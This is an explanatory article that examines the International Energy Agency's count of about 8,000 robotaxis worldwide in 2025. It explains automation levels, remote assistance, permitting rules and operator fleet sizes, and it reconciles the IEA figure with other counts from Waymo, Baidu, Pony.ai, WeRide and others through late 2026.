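# The International Energy Agency's count of about 8,000 robotaxis worldwide

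## What is a robotaxi?

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers and drives itself within a defined area. About 8,000 were in use in 2025, most of them in the United States and China, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a chapter of the International Energy Agency's yearly *Global EV Outlook*. The agency, an intergovernmental organisation in Paris, publishes statistics and forecasts on every form of energy, and it counts robotaxis as part of its work on electric cars.

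### Levels of automation

Many ordinary cars already do part of the driving, but they differ from a robotaxi in what the person inside has to do. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE International, sets out the usual scale of driving automation. The scale runs from Level 0, where the driver gets at most warnings and emergency braking, to Level 5, a car that could drive itself anywhere, which nobody has built.

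At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and stays responsible for the driving. A familiar example is adaptive cruise control combined with lane-keeping assist on a motorway. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives this rule of thumb: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The IEA estimates that around half of the new cars sold in 2025 had Level 2 features. The most advanced of these let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but the drivers are still responsible for the driving.

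At Level 3, drivers may look away but must take over when the car prompts them. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022, according to Fortune (2024). The IEA reports that it worked only on certain German and American motorways, in heavy traffic and good weather, at up to 95 km/h, and gave drivers ten seconds' warning before they had to take over. The manufacturer is legally responsible while such a system is active, and S&P Global (2026) gives this as the reason for the tight limits on where it works. Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from its latest model update in early 2026, and told WardsAuto that certification in the United States was a complex, state-by-state process. China, meanwhile, has approved its first two Level 3 models, one of which may drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, according to Xinhua's *China grants first Level-3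 autonomous driving vehicle permits* (2025).

A Level 4 car needs no human ready to take over, but it works only within set places and conditions. The best-known examples are the cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the occupant's role as "system drives, you ride". Because there is no driver to hold responsible, responsibility moves to the company. In California, for instance, police who see a self-driving car break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer, under the rules in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

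The "set places and conditions" that make up the car's service area can be narrow. In February 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services in the state, let Waymo carry paying passengers in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties at any hour and at up to 65 mph. Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, could do so only on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph. Neither company could operate in heavy rain or heavy fog (CPUC, 2022).

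Those permits also required a safety operator, an employee in the vehicle who watches the system and can intervene. A Level 4 car can still have a safety operator because the level describes what the system can do without help. A car is called driverless only when it operates with no human driver or safety operator inside. Companies often keep someone in the seat for months or years before they trust the system to operate alone.

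### A ride from booking to drop-off

The passenger enters a destination in the operator's own app or in a ride-hailing app such as Uber, Lyft or Bolt. Dispatch software then assigns a car, usually an available one nearby with enough charge for the trip. The car drives to the pickup point empty, and the passenger gets in and starts the ride.

The car's computer repeats a short cycle many times a second, beginning with sensing. Cameras capture colour and shape, which the software needs to recognise traffic lights, signs and lane markings. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure the distance and speed of objects, even in rain or darkness. Lidar does something similar with laser light and builds a precise three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Andrew Chatham, a senior director at Waymo, told ABC Audio in an interview published on Good Morning America's website that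 the company uses all three and covers the full circle around the car. Tesla uses only cameras.

The software then sorts what the sensors detect into categories such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and predicts where each road user could be over the next few seconds. It usually predicts several possible paths for each, some more likely than others. Planning software compares routes the car could take, rejects those that would bring it too close to anyone's probable path, and chooses from the rest by weighing progress, comfort and the traffic rules. For example, if a cyclist is approaching a parked van from behind, the software predicts that the cyclist may swing out, and plans to slow down and leave room. The process repeats a fraction of a second later, when new measurements arrive.

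Sometimes a robotaxi's software can't work out what to do. Joel Ricks Johnson, an Arizona YouTuber who has filmed more than 170 Waymo rides, told ABC15 about a car that tried to turn right but couldn't because traffic cones were in the lane. For such cases, companies have remote assistance staff who respond to the car's requests or guide it when it is stuck. At Waymo, the car sends a request, and an employee looks through its cameras and answers a multiple-choice question or suggests a path. The car's software checks the suggestion against its own sensors and can reject or delay it. In one case that Waymo has published, the car waited for a cyclist to pass before following a suggested route.

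According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these staff were on duty at any one time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. This ratio works only because nobody watches a particular car continuously.

How much control remote staff have varies by company. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this in February 2026, and his office published their replies together. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that the driverless-truck company's remote staff can only give information and advice, and cannot steer or brake. Waymo, Zoox, Motional, Nuro and May Mobility described their own staff in much the same way. Tesla, however, said its staff may drive a car directly as a last resort, taking over at 2 mph or less and going no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off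 a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February had used it only in training. In China, Baidu and WeRide go further and use remote driving, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that all robotaxis have remote drivers of some kind. He thinks the companies' distinction between steering a car remotely and advising it distracts from whether car and staff together are safe enough. A person who suggests a path round an obstacle can indeed cause a mistake without touching the steering. But the distinction matters when the connection is poor. Signals take about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and the company's US centres, and about 250 for centres abroad. That delay is a serious handicap to someone steering in traffic, but much less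 of one to someone advising a car that still brakes and avoids collisions by itself.

It is hard to tell how often cars need this help, because Waymo and May Mobility both treat the rate as a business secret. Motional told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026, but these shares don't show whether the number of sessions fell.

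Remote help can also fail when it is most urgent. After a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, and a police officer had to get in and drive the car away (Axios, *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026). California's new rules require companies to respond to emergency services' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. In less serious breakdowns, Waymo calls the passenger through the car's speakers and sends a roadside team if the car cannot continue.

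At the end of most rides, the car pulls over near the destination and the passenger gets out. Remote staff can use the cameras to check that the cabin is empty and clean. The car then drives to its next passenger or to a charger, since all robotaxis now in service are battery-electric. The distance it covers without a passenger is called its empty mileage.

### The stages of a launch

A company that enters a new city usually starts by mapping it. Employees drive sensor-equipped cars through the streets to record lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, and the robotaxis later compare what their sensors detect with this map to find their exact position. The company then tests the cars with a safety operator before moving to driverless testing, often with its own employees as the first riders. Waymo had reached that stage at Miami's airport in late 2025, according to its *Delivering more for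 our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025). Rides for the public come last, free at first in many cities, and the service becomes commercial only when the company starts charging for them.

California has turned much of this sequence into law. Before applying for commercial deployment, a manufacturer of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety operator and another 50,000 without one. It must also present a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. The utilities commission has its own permits for carrying passengers. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* divides these by whether a safety operator is on board and whether the company may charge for rides.

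| | Safety operator in the car | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| **Free rides** | Drivered Pilot | Driverless Pilot |
| **Paid rides** | Drivered Deployment | Driverless Deployment |

The table shows why "paid" and "driverless" should not be used interchangeably. A company can charge for rides with an employee in the front seat, or run cars with nobody in that seat and charge nothing. Waymo holds all four permits, so it can run all four kinds of trip at the same time, and a passer-by could not tell from a car's bodywork which kind it was making.

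Suppose a company owns 100 identical cars. Sixty sell driverless rides, 15 sell rides with a safety operator, 10 carry employees for free and 15 are still mapping or testing. Its robotaxi fleet could reasonably be counted as 60, 75, 85 or 100 cars, depending on the definition. Legal definitions do not settle which number to use. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) cites California's definition, which covers any vehicle with technology capable of driving "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person" and so would include all 100 cars.

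Counting cities raises the same problem. S&P Global (2025) described the fleet of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, as "active in eight cities" in late 2025, but Zoox had only just begun testing in one of them, Washington, D.C. A city can also change category between counts. In December 2026, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that fully driverless service had just started on the Las Vegas Strip.

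The hardest cases to classify fall between Level 2 and Level 4. A taxi whose driver is supervising a Level 2 system looks just like a robotaxi with a safety operator, because in both a person sits in the front seat while the wheel turns by itself. Tesla told Senator Markey that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, but the IEA wrote in 2026 that Tesla had yet to gain Level 4 approval. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2025) has put driver-assistance systems on the agenda of the rule-making it opened in August 2025.

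### From the first paid rides to 2025

Waymo began in 2009 as a research project at Google. In December 2018 it started charging passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, at first with safety operators in the cars. It opened driverless rides there to the general public in October 2020. Chinese companies soon followed. WeRide opened a service in Guangzhou in late 2019, and Baidu's Apollo Go offered free rides in Changsha in 2020. Apollo Go charged its first fares in Beijing in 2021 and was selling driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing by August 2022. In 2024 it had more than 400 driverless cars in Wuhan, running day and night, according to Counterpoint Research.

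In June 2022, General Motors' Cruise became the first company to win California's permit for paid driverless rides. The permit covered 30 cars, at night and in fair weather, according to TaxiPoint's *FULLY AUTONOMOUS FARE PAYING TAXIS ARRIVE*. In August 2023 the state allowed both Cruise and Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On October 2, a human driver in the city hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Robotaxis normally pull over to make a bad situation safe, but here it made the injury worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, as Fortune noted, and Cruise halted its service across the country. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

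The industry kept growing after Cruise's exit. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and the world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Waymo ranked first and three of the five leading operators were Chinese.

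## What does the figure of 8,000 count?

The figure comes from one sentence in the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), a report of nearly 300 pages on electric vehicles. The agency wrote that the robotaxi fleet "more than doubled to reach 8 000 vehicles" in 2025, spread across around 20 cities. According to the report, most commercial services are in China and the United States, Dubai and Abu Dhabi also have them, and testing has begun in Europe, Japan and Korea.

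The sentence doesn't give an exact date for the count, but it describes growth during 2025 to a final total, which most naturally means the total at the end of that year. The IEA presented the report at a webinar on 20 May 2026 and issued a revised version with the same number by the end of that month. No IEA publication of November 2026 appears to repeat or update the figure, and the IEA's web page for the report showed no update as of 18 November. The figure of 8,000 is therefore almost a year old if used for the size of the fleet in late 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put Waymo's fleet alone at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026.

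"More than doubled" implies that the world had fewer than 4,000 robotaxis at the end of 2024 and gained more than 4,000 in a year. Company announcements are consistent with this. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, had around 250 cars at the start of 2025, and Waymo said in May that it had passed 1,500, according to InsideEVs. By the end of the year, Pony.ai's fleet had more than quadrupled, and Waymo's had roughly doubled since May. Together they had added about 2,500 cars, not counting Waymo's growth before May.

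### What the IEA means by the fleet

The IEA does not define the fleet it counted or name a source for the total. The only link in the IEA's paragraph leads to a WeRide press release about a service with Uber. The agency usually names its sources. For electric car sales, for example, its technical slides list the country submissions, trade associations and commercial databases behind each chart.

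The closest the report comes to a definition is a note on the next page, under a chart of the number of cities with commercial robotaxi services. The note defines a service as commercial if the public can use it for a fee "without a safety driver needing to be present". The chart's data come from Bloomberg's Self-Driving Vehicle Tracker and run to March 2026. The technical slides contain no fleet count, but they also list BNEF, Bloomberg's energy research business, among the sources for the page that covers robotaxis. The 8,000 figure may well come from Bloomberg too, but the IEA does not say so.

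Even if the chart's definition applies to the fleet, it defines services rather than individual cars. A city qualifies once a company sells driverless rides there, but the note doesn't specify whether the 8,000 includes that company's test cars, idle cars and cars with safety operators. The IEA's description of robotaxis as Level 4 doesn't settle this either.

The companies' figures suggest that the IEA's total includes at least some test cars. Any count of the world's robotaxis has to start from what operators publish, and operators count generously. WeRide (2026) announced a global fleet of 1,125 robotaxis in March 2026. It had just over 250 outside China and the United States, and a "commercial and testing fleet" of more than 800 in China. The global figure is too large to exclude the Chinese test cars.

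Pony.ai counts cars as they leave the factory. *PONY AI Inc. Scales with 160% Robotaxi Revenues Growth YoY* (2026), its results for 2025, puts the fleet at more than 1,400 vehicles and specifies in a footnote that 1,446 "had been produced" by 25 March. Some of those cars could have been waiting for permits, sensor calibration or a depot with enough chargers. EVMagz reported that Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis on 30 September 2025. Of these, 667 were its seventh-generation model, which began fully driverless service in Beijing, Guangzhou and Shenzhen only in the following three months. More than two-thirds of the September fleet had therefore not yet started the kind of service the IEA calls commercial.

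A researcher could remove such cars from a world total only if each company broke down its fleet by use, and neither announcement includes that breakdown. The IEA's 8,000 is best read as the number of robotaxis that companies had built and assigned to their fleets. Fewer would probably have picked up a paying passenger with nobody in the front seat.

### Around 20 cities, or more than 20?

The IEA places the 8,000 vehicles in "around 20 cities", but writes in the same chapter that driverless taxis already operate commercially in "more than 20 cities". Different dates may explain the difference, since the sentence about the fleet describes 2025 and the chart's latest data are from March 2026. The chart's scale stops at 25, so the higher count can't be much above 20.

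At the other end of the chart, in 2020, there were few robotaxis to count. BCG, a consulting firm, found that Phoenix was the only city with robotaxis open to the public that year. BCG must have left out the early services of WeRide and Apollo Go in China, perhaps because the cars had safety operators, so its count of cities also depends on the definition used.

Companies' own city counts run much higher than the IEA's. WeRide says its vehicles are in more than 40 cities, but these include self-driving buses, vans and street sweepers. Gasgoo's *WeRide's Global Robotaxi Fleet Reaches 1,023 Vehicles* (2026) mentions more than 10 "core cities" and names three where the company ran driverless commercial robotaxis: Guangzhou, Beijing and Abu Dhabi. WeRide's city count therefore depends on which vehicles and services are included. Apollo Go alone had given rides in 26 cities by February 2026, according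 to KrASIA's *Baidu Q4 results show legacy declines offset by AI growth*. This total is higher than the IEA's worldwide count and presumably includes cities where the rides were free or had a safety operator.

The IEA seems to have counted only cities with commercial services, and it plots pre-commercial projects in a separate chart. It's less clear whether it counted only cars in commercial service. If it assigned each company's whole fleet to the cities with commercial services, the 8,000 would include test cars from cities that are not among the 20.

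News reports changed the details again. A story by the news agency AFP, published on 7 June 2026 in Digital Journal as *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026) and also carried by Business Recorder, put the 8,000 vehicles in "more than two dozen major cities", all in China and the United States. The IEA's text supports neither detail. More than two dozen means at least 25, the top of the chart's scale, and the IEA's total covers the world. Limiting the count to two countries leaves out the services in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, although WeRide's 250 or so cars outside China and the United States would be only about 3% of 8,000. The trade site GreentechLead stayed closer to the IEA's text, with "more than 20 cities, primarily in China and the United States".

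### Adding up the operators' fleets

The IEA doesn't show how it reached 8,000, so testing the number requires adding up the fleets of individual companies.

Waymo's fleet size is the easiest to establish because the company had to report it to a regulator. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had sometimes stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and capable of driverless operation. Waymo installed the corrected software between 5 and 17 November, so the number describes the fleet in about mid-November.

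For the same month, however, S&P Global put Waymo's fleet at roughly 2,500. Growth can't explain a difference of more than 500 cars within a few weeks. One likely reason is that the recall covered every car able to drive itself with nobody inside, including those not yet open to the public. Waymo was already running driverless cars in Miami and was about to start in Dallas, Houston, Orlando and San Antonio, but it didn't plan to take public riders in these cities until 2026. S&P Global's figure may also be a rounded number that Waymo had released some time earlier.

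Pony.ai had 1,159 robotaxis on the last day of 2025, according to EVMagz. The WeRide count closest to that date is Gasgoo's, of 1,023 vehicles on 12 January 2026. Tesla's fleet was much smaller. Parsers VC (2025) reported in December that Tesla still used supervisors and planned to double its Austin fleet to 60 cars, which implies that it had about 30 at the time. The IEA may have left these out, since it wrote that Tesla lacked Level 4 approval, but 30 cars would be too few to change the rounded total.

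Apollo Go is the hardest to place. It has no comparable count for the end of the year, but the number of rides allows a rough estimate. Baidu (2026) reported 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 37,000 a day. Dividing this by the number of rides each car gives in a day produces a fleet size:

- At 15 rides per car, WeRide's average in China over the six months to March 2026, Apollo Go would have needed about 2,500 cars.
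- At 20 rides per car, it would have needed about 1,850. Waymo was close to this rate in June 2026, when Axios reported more than 500,000 paid trips a week from 3,500 vehicles.
- At 25 rides per car, which Pony.ai's newest cars reached in Shenzhen on their best day, it would have needed about 1,500.

These are estimates of how many cars were needed to provide the rides. They don't include any cars that Apollo Go kept for testing or in storage.

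| Operator | Robotaxis | Date | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,067 | Mid-November 2025 | Cars capable of driverless operation, whether or not open to the public | NHTSA |
| Apollo Go | About 1,500 to 2,500 | October to December 2025 | Estimate of cars giving driverless rides | Calculated from Baidu's rides |
| Pony.ai | 1,159 | 31 December 2025 | Company's total, probably all cars produced | EVMagz |
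| WeRide | 1,023 | 12 January 2026 | Company's worldwide total, probably with test cars | Gasgoo |
| Tesla | About 30 | December 2025 | Cars in Austin, with safety operators | Parsers VC |
| Zoox and smaller operators | Not included | | No comparable year-end count | |
| **Total** | **About 6,800 to 7,800** | | | |

The total is 200 to 1,200 short of 8,000. Part of the difference must come from companies missing from the table, such as Zoox, Motional and May Mobility. The rest could easily be additional Apollo Go cars. If the five named operators had exactly 8,000 cars between them, Apollo Go would have had about 2,700, each giving 13 or 14 rides a day. That is a little below WeRide's average, which is plausible for a company that was expanding and still bringing new cars into service.

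The IEA's number is therefore plausible, but only on a broad definition. Reaching a total near 8,000 requires counting the higher of Waymo's two November figures, all of Pony.ai's production and WeRide's test cars.

### Why Berg Insight counted 6,500

Other analysts arrived at lower totals for the same year. *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn* (Malinga, 2026) reports that Berg Insight, a Swedish market research firm, counted 6,500 robotaxis at the end of 2025. Analysts at the bank Macquarie estimated around 7,000, according to *The global fleet of self-driving taxis is expected to exceed 3 million* (GMT8 Press, 2026).

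Berg Insight defines robotaxi services as those where the system does the driving "either with or without an onboard safety driver". That is wider than the IEA's definition of a commercial service and should have produced a higher number. Berg Insight's lower count is therefore unlikely to result from leaving out cars with safety operators.

A better explanation, based on the table, is that Berg Insight may have used the lower figure for Waymo, 2,500 cars instead of 3,067. With Waymo at 3,067, a world total of 6,500 would leave only about 1,200 cars for Apollo Go, even with no other operators in the count. Each car would have had to give 30 rides a day for three months, more than the 26 that WeRide reports for its peak periods. With Waymo at 2,500, about 1,800 cars are left for Apollo Go, and the rate drops to 21 rides a day, close to Waymo's own. Berg Insight could also have excluded cars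 that Pony.ai had built but not yet put to work, which would likewise leave more cars for Apollo Go.

The IEA's and Berg Insight's counts differ by 1,500 cars. Waymo's two November counts differ by nearly 600, and the range for Apollo Go spans 1,000. Together, these two uncertainties are large enough to explain the whole difference.

Sales data can't settle which total is right. S&P Global (2026) estimates that companies bought fewer than 10,000 Level 4 vehicles for passenger services in 2025. This is consistent with a fleet that grew by more than 4,000, but also with either total. Unlike a fleet count, sales figures leave out cars bought in earlier years and include cars that have not yet entered service.

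For most purposes, "between 6,500 and 8,000 at the end of 2025" is safer than either number alone. The IEA's figure is useful for showing the scale of the industry, but it is too imprecise for calculations such as rides or crashes per car, where the choice of total could change the result by a fifth.

### Robotaxis on Uber

In the same chapter, the IEA wrote that ride-hailing companies "such as Uber, Lyft and Bolt" had partnered with developers of self-driving technology but were "not yet offering commercial services". It added that many of the partnerships were aiming to launch in 2026 and 2027.

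This was already out of date for Uber in 2025. In December, S&P Global reported that Waymo had expanded to Austin and Atlanta in collaboration with Uber. In November, WeRide and Uber had started selling fully driverless rides in Abu Dhabi, which passengers could book as an UberX or under a new "Autonomous" option. WeRide's permit there removed the need for a safety operator, so the service met the IEA's definition of commercial. The IEA's paragraph containing the figure of 8,000 links to a press release about WeRide's commercial service with Uber, and the next page links to Uber's announcement of a launch with Motional in Las Vegas.

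A reader would conclude from the IEA's wording that nobody could book a robotaxi through Uber in 2025, which is wrong. A more generous reading is that the IEA meant services that ride-hailing companies run themselves. Uber matches passengers with cars, while Waymo or WeRide supplies the driving system, and S&P Global describes Uber's strategy as being a platform for other companies' vehicles. Uber would then have had no commercial service of its own, although its partners did. This reading is hard to accept because the IEA's next sentence is about partnerships that had yet to launch.

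The error should not affect the 8,000 if the IEA counted each car under the company whose system drives it, as the table above does. A Waymo car in Austin is then one robotaxi, whichever app the passenger uses. Adding the ride-hailing companies' fleets to the developers' fleets would count some cars twice. That mistake will become easier to make as more robotaxis move onto Uber and its competitors.

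## Who runs the robotaxis in the United States and China?

Waymo runs most of the robotaxis in the United States, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run most of those in China. By the autumn of 2026, Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide had about 9,000 cars in total, more than the IEA counted worldwide for 2025. The 9,000 includes about 600 WeRide cars in the Middle East but excludes Baidu's Apollo Go, which does not publish its fleet size.

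| Operator | Where it carries passengers | Latest fleet | Latest ride figure | Driverless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 US metropolitan areas | About 4,000 (October 2026) | More than 500,000 paid rides a week | Yes, but not on freeways since 11 November |
| Tesla | Austin, San Francisco Bay Area, Las Vegas | No count that separates driverless cars | — | Some cars in Austin; drivers in the Bay Area |
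| Zoox | Las Vegas, San Francisco | No recent count | — | Yes |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Not published | — | Yes, since 2 December 2026 |
| Apollo Go | 30 cities worldwide, at different stages | Not published | 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025 | In some cities |
| Pony.ai | Beijing, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Shanghai and others | 2,768 worldwide (30 September 2026) | — | Yes, in the four cities named |
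| WeRide | Guangzhou, Beijing and cities abroad | More than 2,300 worldwide (31 October 2026) | 21 rides per car per day in China | Yes, in Guangzhou and Beijing |

### Waymo's fleet, city by city

Waymo does not publish the size of its city fleets. Bloomberg estimated them at the start of September 2026, when Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver and reached 13 metropolitan areas. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduced the estimates, and these are the ten largest fleets:

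| Metropolitan area | Waymo cars | Service area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | More than 1,200 | More than 860 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 310 |
| Phoenix | More than 500 | More than 900 |
| Austin | More than 300 | More than 390 |
| Atlanta | More than 200 | More than 260 |
| Miami | More than 200 | 260 |
| Nashville | More than 100 | 155 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |
| Orlando | More than 50 | 150 |
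| Houston | More than 50 | 130 |

The minimum figures add up to about 3,600 cars, and newer markets such as San Antonio and Denver had a few dozen each. That total is between the 3,500 cars that Axios reported in June and the 4,000 that *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) gives 4,000 to 4,500 cars for the same month and counts 15 metropolitan areas.

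Nearly 60% of the cars in the table were in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and California's share of the rides may be higher. According to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week, its busiest month there so far. The only national figure is a rounded one of more than 500,000 paid rides a week, which Axios reported in June and which was still the usual figure in November. California supplied about 70% of the rides if the national total in September was close to 500,000, or about 60%, in line with its share of the cars, if the total had grown to 600,000. The California number is more reliable because it comes from data Waymo must file with the CPUC.

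Waymo was still expanding in late October, when it added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 km²) to its service areas within a week, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Two weeks later, its robotaxis could no longer drive on freeways.

### Tesla, Zoox and Motional

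Tesla's fleet is hard to count because the company sells rides both with and without an employee behind the wheel. In Austin, it began offering rides in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it started sending out a few cars with no employee on board. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an employee sits behind the wheel and supervises a driver-assistance system, which makes those cars Level 2 taxis no matter how little the employee touches the wheel.

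Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that more than 500 cars were carrying paying customers in Austin and the Bay Area combined. A month earlier, Tesla had been planning to raise its Austin fleet to 60. Most of the 500 must therefore have been Bay Area cars with drivers, and only a handful were driverless. Adding Tesla's total to Waymo's mixes cars that have drivers with driverless ones.

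Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so a person cannot drive it, and its passengers sit facing each other. Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco two months later. It joined the Uber app in Las Vegas in November 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026).

Motional, which is mostly owned by the Korean carmaker Hyundai, followed on 2 December. Its cars had been on the Uber app in Las Vegas since March with an employee behind the wheel, and they now run without one, according to *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026). A passenger who orders an UberX, an Uber Comfort or one of the electric options may get a driverless Hyundai Ioniq 5 at no extra cost, and can switch to a human driver. The pickup points cover the Strip, including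 the casinos' own pickup zones, as well as Downtown and the Town Square shopping area. The cars don't yet go to the airport, which is a serious limitation in a city with so many tourists.

Modern Robotics & A.I. found no published fleet size for Motional and reported that the fleet would start small. For now, Motional's launch adds a driverless operator but few cars. It also makes Las Vegas the first American city where Uber passengers can get a driverless car from two companies. Tesla and Waymo compete with those two companies there.

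### Who grants permission in the United States

In the United States, the federal regulator, NHTSA, sets standards for how vehicles are built and the states decide who or what may drive them, so no single authority approves a robotaxi service.

A company that starts with an ordinary car can easily meet the federal standards. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior approval, and an Ioniq 5 with extra sensors still has the steering wheel, pedals and mirrors that the standards were written for. Zoox's vehicle lacks them and needs an exemption, which NHTSA granted in August 2025 for demonstration rides. To sell rides in such a vehicle, a manufacturer needs a broader exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. At that limit, Zoox would need more than a year and a half to match the number of vehicles Waymo had on the road in October 2026.

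NHTSA can also order or oversee recalls, as in the school bus case of December 2025, but it doesn't decide whether Waymo may start service in Denver.

California splits that decision between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a car may drive on public roads without a human driver, and the CPUC licenses the passenger service. A company needs approval from both agencies to start, and either one can stop it. As of early 2026, Tesla had a DMV permit to test with a driver but no permit for driverless cars, so its Bay Area service has people behind the wheel.

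In November 2026 the DMV barred the largest operator, Waymo, from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars had entered a freeway construction zone. The next day, a Waymo car on a San Francisco freeway tried to get round a California Highway Patrol vehicle that was holding back traffic, and a video of it spread online. The ban came on 11 November, according to *加州禁令引发连锁反应，Waymo暂停全美Robotaxi高速公路服务* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家, which draws on the Guardian. The DMV said that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones with crews and machinery in them, and that a similar incident had occurred on 18 May. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) quotes the agency's reason as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the work-zone incidents on Highway 101 had caused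 no injuries or collisions.

That reply is only a partial answer. A road crew relies on drivers staying outside the cones, and a car that enters the zone removes that protection even if it hits no one. The earlier May incident also makes it harder to treat November's as a one-off.

The ban covers driverless testing as well as paid rides, and the DMV will lift it only when Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. After the ban began, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in every other state, which it announced on 17 November, according to CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026). It still runs freeway tests outside California with trained staff in the driver's seat, and has given no date for resuming service.

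Waymo had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to Bloomberg's September estimates, those five markets had about 3,100 of its cars, more than 85% of the total in the table. The cars still run on city streets, so the fleet has not shrunk. But a trip across Phoenix or Los Angeles now takes much longer, and some passengers will choose a human driver instead.

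California's response was far milder than in 2023, when it suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits after one crash. This time the DMV stopped the service on only one type of road.

To run driverless cars in Arizona, a company must send the state's transport department a written statement that the cars can obey traffic law and bring themselves to a safe stop if the system fails. It must also give police a plan for dealing with the cars, but it doesn't need a permit like California's. To charge passengers, it needs much the same permit as a ride-hailing company. Waymo chose the Phoenix suburbs for its first paid rides in 2018, when California had no permit that allowed companies to charge for driverless rides.

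Texas had even looser rules. A 2017 state law barred cities, including Austin, from regulating robotaxis, and a company needed little more than a registered, insured car that recorded its own data. A law passed in 2025 requires companies to get state authorisation, which officials can suspend or restrict if a company's cars endanger the public. Texas still doesn't require 100,000 miles of testing or a separate passenger permit, as California does. Nevada, where Motional and Zoox operate, also lets companies certify their own cars but requires a permit to charge passengers.

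### Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide

Pony.ai publishes the clearest fleet number of the three Chinese companies. It had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026, according to its third-quarter results, Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It had 1,159 at the end of 2025. Pony.ai builds its newest generation in three models, with the Chinese carmakers BAIC and GAC and with Toyota, and all three now carry paying passengers with no one else on board.

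Pony.ai's largest service area is in Guangzhou. The company used to run separate areas in the city centre and in Nansha, a coastal district far to the south. It has now joined them into one area of more than 1,000 km², and passengers can book trips between the two districts. The combined area is larger than any of Waymo's service areas in September. In Shenzhen, Pony.ai is the only company selling driverless rides at the airport. It has added driverless cars with new permits to its service in Pudong, Shanghai's eastern district, and has begun deployment in Hangzhou, Chongqing and Hengqin, an island next to Macau.

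WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis on 31 October, 26% more than a quarter earlier. The company's quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), put about 600 of these in the Middle East, up from about 400 at the end of July. The other 1,700 or so are mostly in China, where the company had just over 800 in March. In its home city, Guangzhou, the service covers all of the Tianhe and Haizhu districts and the core of Huangpu.

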